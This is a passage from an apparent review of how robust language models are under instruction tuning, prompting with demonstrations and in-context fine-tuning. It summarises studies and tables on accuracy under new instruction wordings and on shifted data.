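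A high score on shifted data could then come from pretraining, from the prompt, or from labelled examples that the developer never sees. Comparing such a model with a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI partly compares broad fine-tuning with narrow fine-tuning. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test one pretrained model in four forms: prompted, fine-tuned on the task, instruction-tuned on other tasks and then prompted, and instruction-tuned and then fine-tuned. Mueller and colleagues' comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM covers two of the four. Flan-PaLM did worse on HANS, so training on many tasks does not always protect against shortcuts.

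Instruction tuning can also make a model dependent on the wording of its instructions. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for the MMLU exam questions and 18 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of language tasks. On MMLU and 14 of the BIG-bench tasks, they compared new instructions with instructions from the models' training data. No prompt contained demonstrations. Overall accuracy, in per cent, is the average of MMLU and three types of BIG-bench task, and changes are in percentage points.

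| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Change overall | Change on MMLU | Change on multi-class tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 | −2.2 | −15.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 | −0.9 | −14.0 |

The losses averaged 3.8 points, although the paper's text describes them as more than five. They were small on MMLU, where the new instructions resembled the old ones, and large for Alpaca on tasks with several labels. Accuracy also varied more among new instructions than among familiar ones, with the standard deviation for the larger Flan-T5 rising from 2.1 points to 5.2. Across versions of Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, size did not reduce the loss.

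On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one, provided the wrong task used the same answer format. This suggests the model used instructions partly as a signal for the kind of answer to give. Sun and colleagues used a form of prompt tuning to train a prefix so that instructions with the same meaning produced similar internal vectors, which consistently improved results with new wordings.

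Adding demonstrations (solved examples) to the prompt also helps. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained T5 on most of the 1,616 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection with detailed written instructions, then altered the instructions for tasks the model had not seen. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two types of task, with and without two demonstrations. In answerability tasks, the model judges whether a question can be answered.

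| Instruction | Entailment, no examples | Entailment, two examples | Answerability, no examples | Answerability, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| Common function words removed | 31.6 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 63.2 |
| Words shuffled | 8.6 | 41.5 | 20.1 | 59.4 |
| Instruction from another task | 1.2 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 53.3 |

Adding two examples recovered most of the performance lost to shuffled words. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model that correctly followed the wrong instruction would also score near zero. Gu and colleagues write that a random instruction with examples mostly beats the correct instruction alone. This was true in three of the six task types they scored by exact match, and entailment was not one of them.

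These experiments used older models, but in 2026 Martin and Roger's trained classifiers still sometimes ignored new prompts on text from a familiar domain.

### Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the input

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using demonstrations. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, cite studies from 2023 to 2026 that found this after instruction tuning and after training on translation. In-context fine-tuning is meant to prevent it. Each training input contains a set C of solved examples before the new item x, and training maximises

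> E[log P_θ(y | C, x)]

where y is the right answer for x. The model can learn the task through its weights and still practise using examples, so a developer could later add new examples without training again.

The result depends on how closely the examples in C resemble x. Malu and colleagues trained four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They tested each combination of model and language on general text and on a specialised domain such as medicine, law or religion, which gives 32 configurations. They also ran smaller experiments on writing database queries and on converting requests in three languages into a formal code. Each model had up to five examples in each training input and five in each test input.

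Models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples in their prompts learned to ignore their context. Their accuracy hardly rose when a test prompt included a closely related example. On such prompts, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples, which did worse than the original models. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore weakened the original models' ability to use related examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning with random examples weakened it further.

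Models trained with the most similar examples in every input did use related examples, but they usually translated worse when the test prompt contained none. They were also somewhat more likely to copy translations from the examples. When asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil, one model returned the translation of a demonstration about a fire in an Iraqi prison, although the two sentences shared only the word "Iraq". Malu and colleagues measured this mild increase in copying with deliberately mismatched examples and translations that would not occur in normal use.

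Their remedy, Contrastive-Context, varies how similar the examples are to the item. Half of the training inputs contain random examples, a quarter contain the most similar ones, and a quarter contain one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the inputs in the first two groups, a paraphrase of the item replaces one example. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. Simply mixing inputs that had random examples with inputs that had similar ones worked as well at low and medium similarity. At high similarity, Contrastive-Context did better only because of the paraphrases.

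That advantage comes partly from the test's design. Many of the high-similarity prompts contained a paraphrase of the test sentence together with its correct translation, so the best strategy was to copy that translation. Contrastive-Context had been trained on prompts of exactly this kind. Such prompts are realistic when users correct a model's answers and later ask nearly the same question, but results on them are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar text.

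LM-BFF also trains with similar demonstrations in the input. Its low scores on AdvGLUE could come from the same weakness, since an altered test item may have no close match among the examples. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Malu and colleagues did not study classification.

### Gains over ordinary fine-tuning

The most useful comparison for a developer is between a hybrid and the fine-tuned model it would replace. The table shows how many points higher or lower the hybrid scored on each measure, calculated from the results above. A positive number in the last column means the hybrid scored higher on shifted data.

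| Hybrid | Ordinary fine-tuning it is compared with | Test | Change in-distribution | Change on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Same T5 and data | SQuAD to six other sets | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| LM-BFF | Full training set | GLUE to AdvGLUE | −10.3 | −8.0 |
| PET | Full training set | GLUE to AdvGLUE | −13.1 | −2.1 |
| iPET | Full training set | GLUE to AdvGLUE | −10.9 | −1.2 |
| LM-BFF | 64 examples per label | GLUE to AdvGLUE | +15.2 | +0.4 |
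| PET | 64 examples per label | GLUE to AdvGLUE | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| iPET | 64 examples per label | GLUE to AdvGLUE | +14.6 | +7.2 |

With a full training set, the pattern-based methods narrow the gap only because they lower the in-distribution score more than the shifted one. With few labelled examples, PET and iPET raise both scores. Prompt tuning also produces a gain, but it is uneven and depends on one of the six datasets. Utama and colleagues' penalty on weight changes raised accuracy on HANS with a small loss on MNLI. Weight averaging also has a measured gain, though the evidence comes from images.

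In-context fine-tuning improved translation when the prompt contained related examples, including in specialised domains. There is no comparable figure for instruction tuning, because the studies of its sensitivity to instruction wording did not include the same models fine-tuned on a single task.
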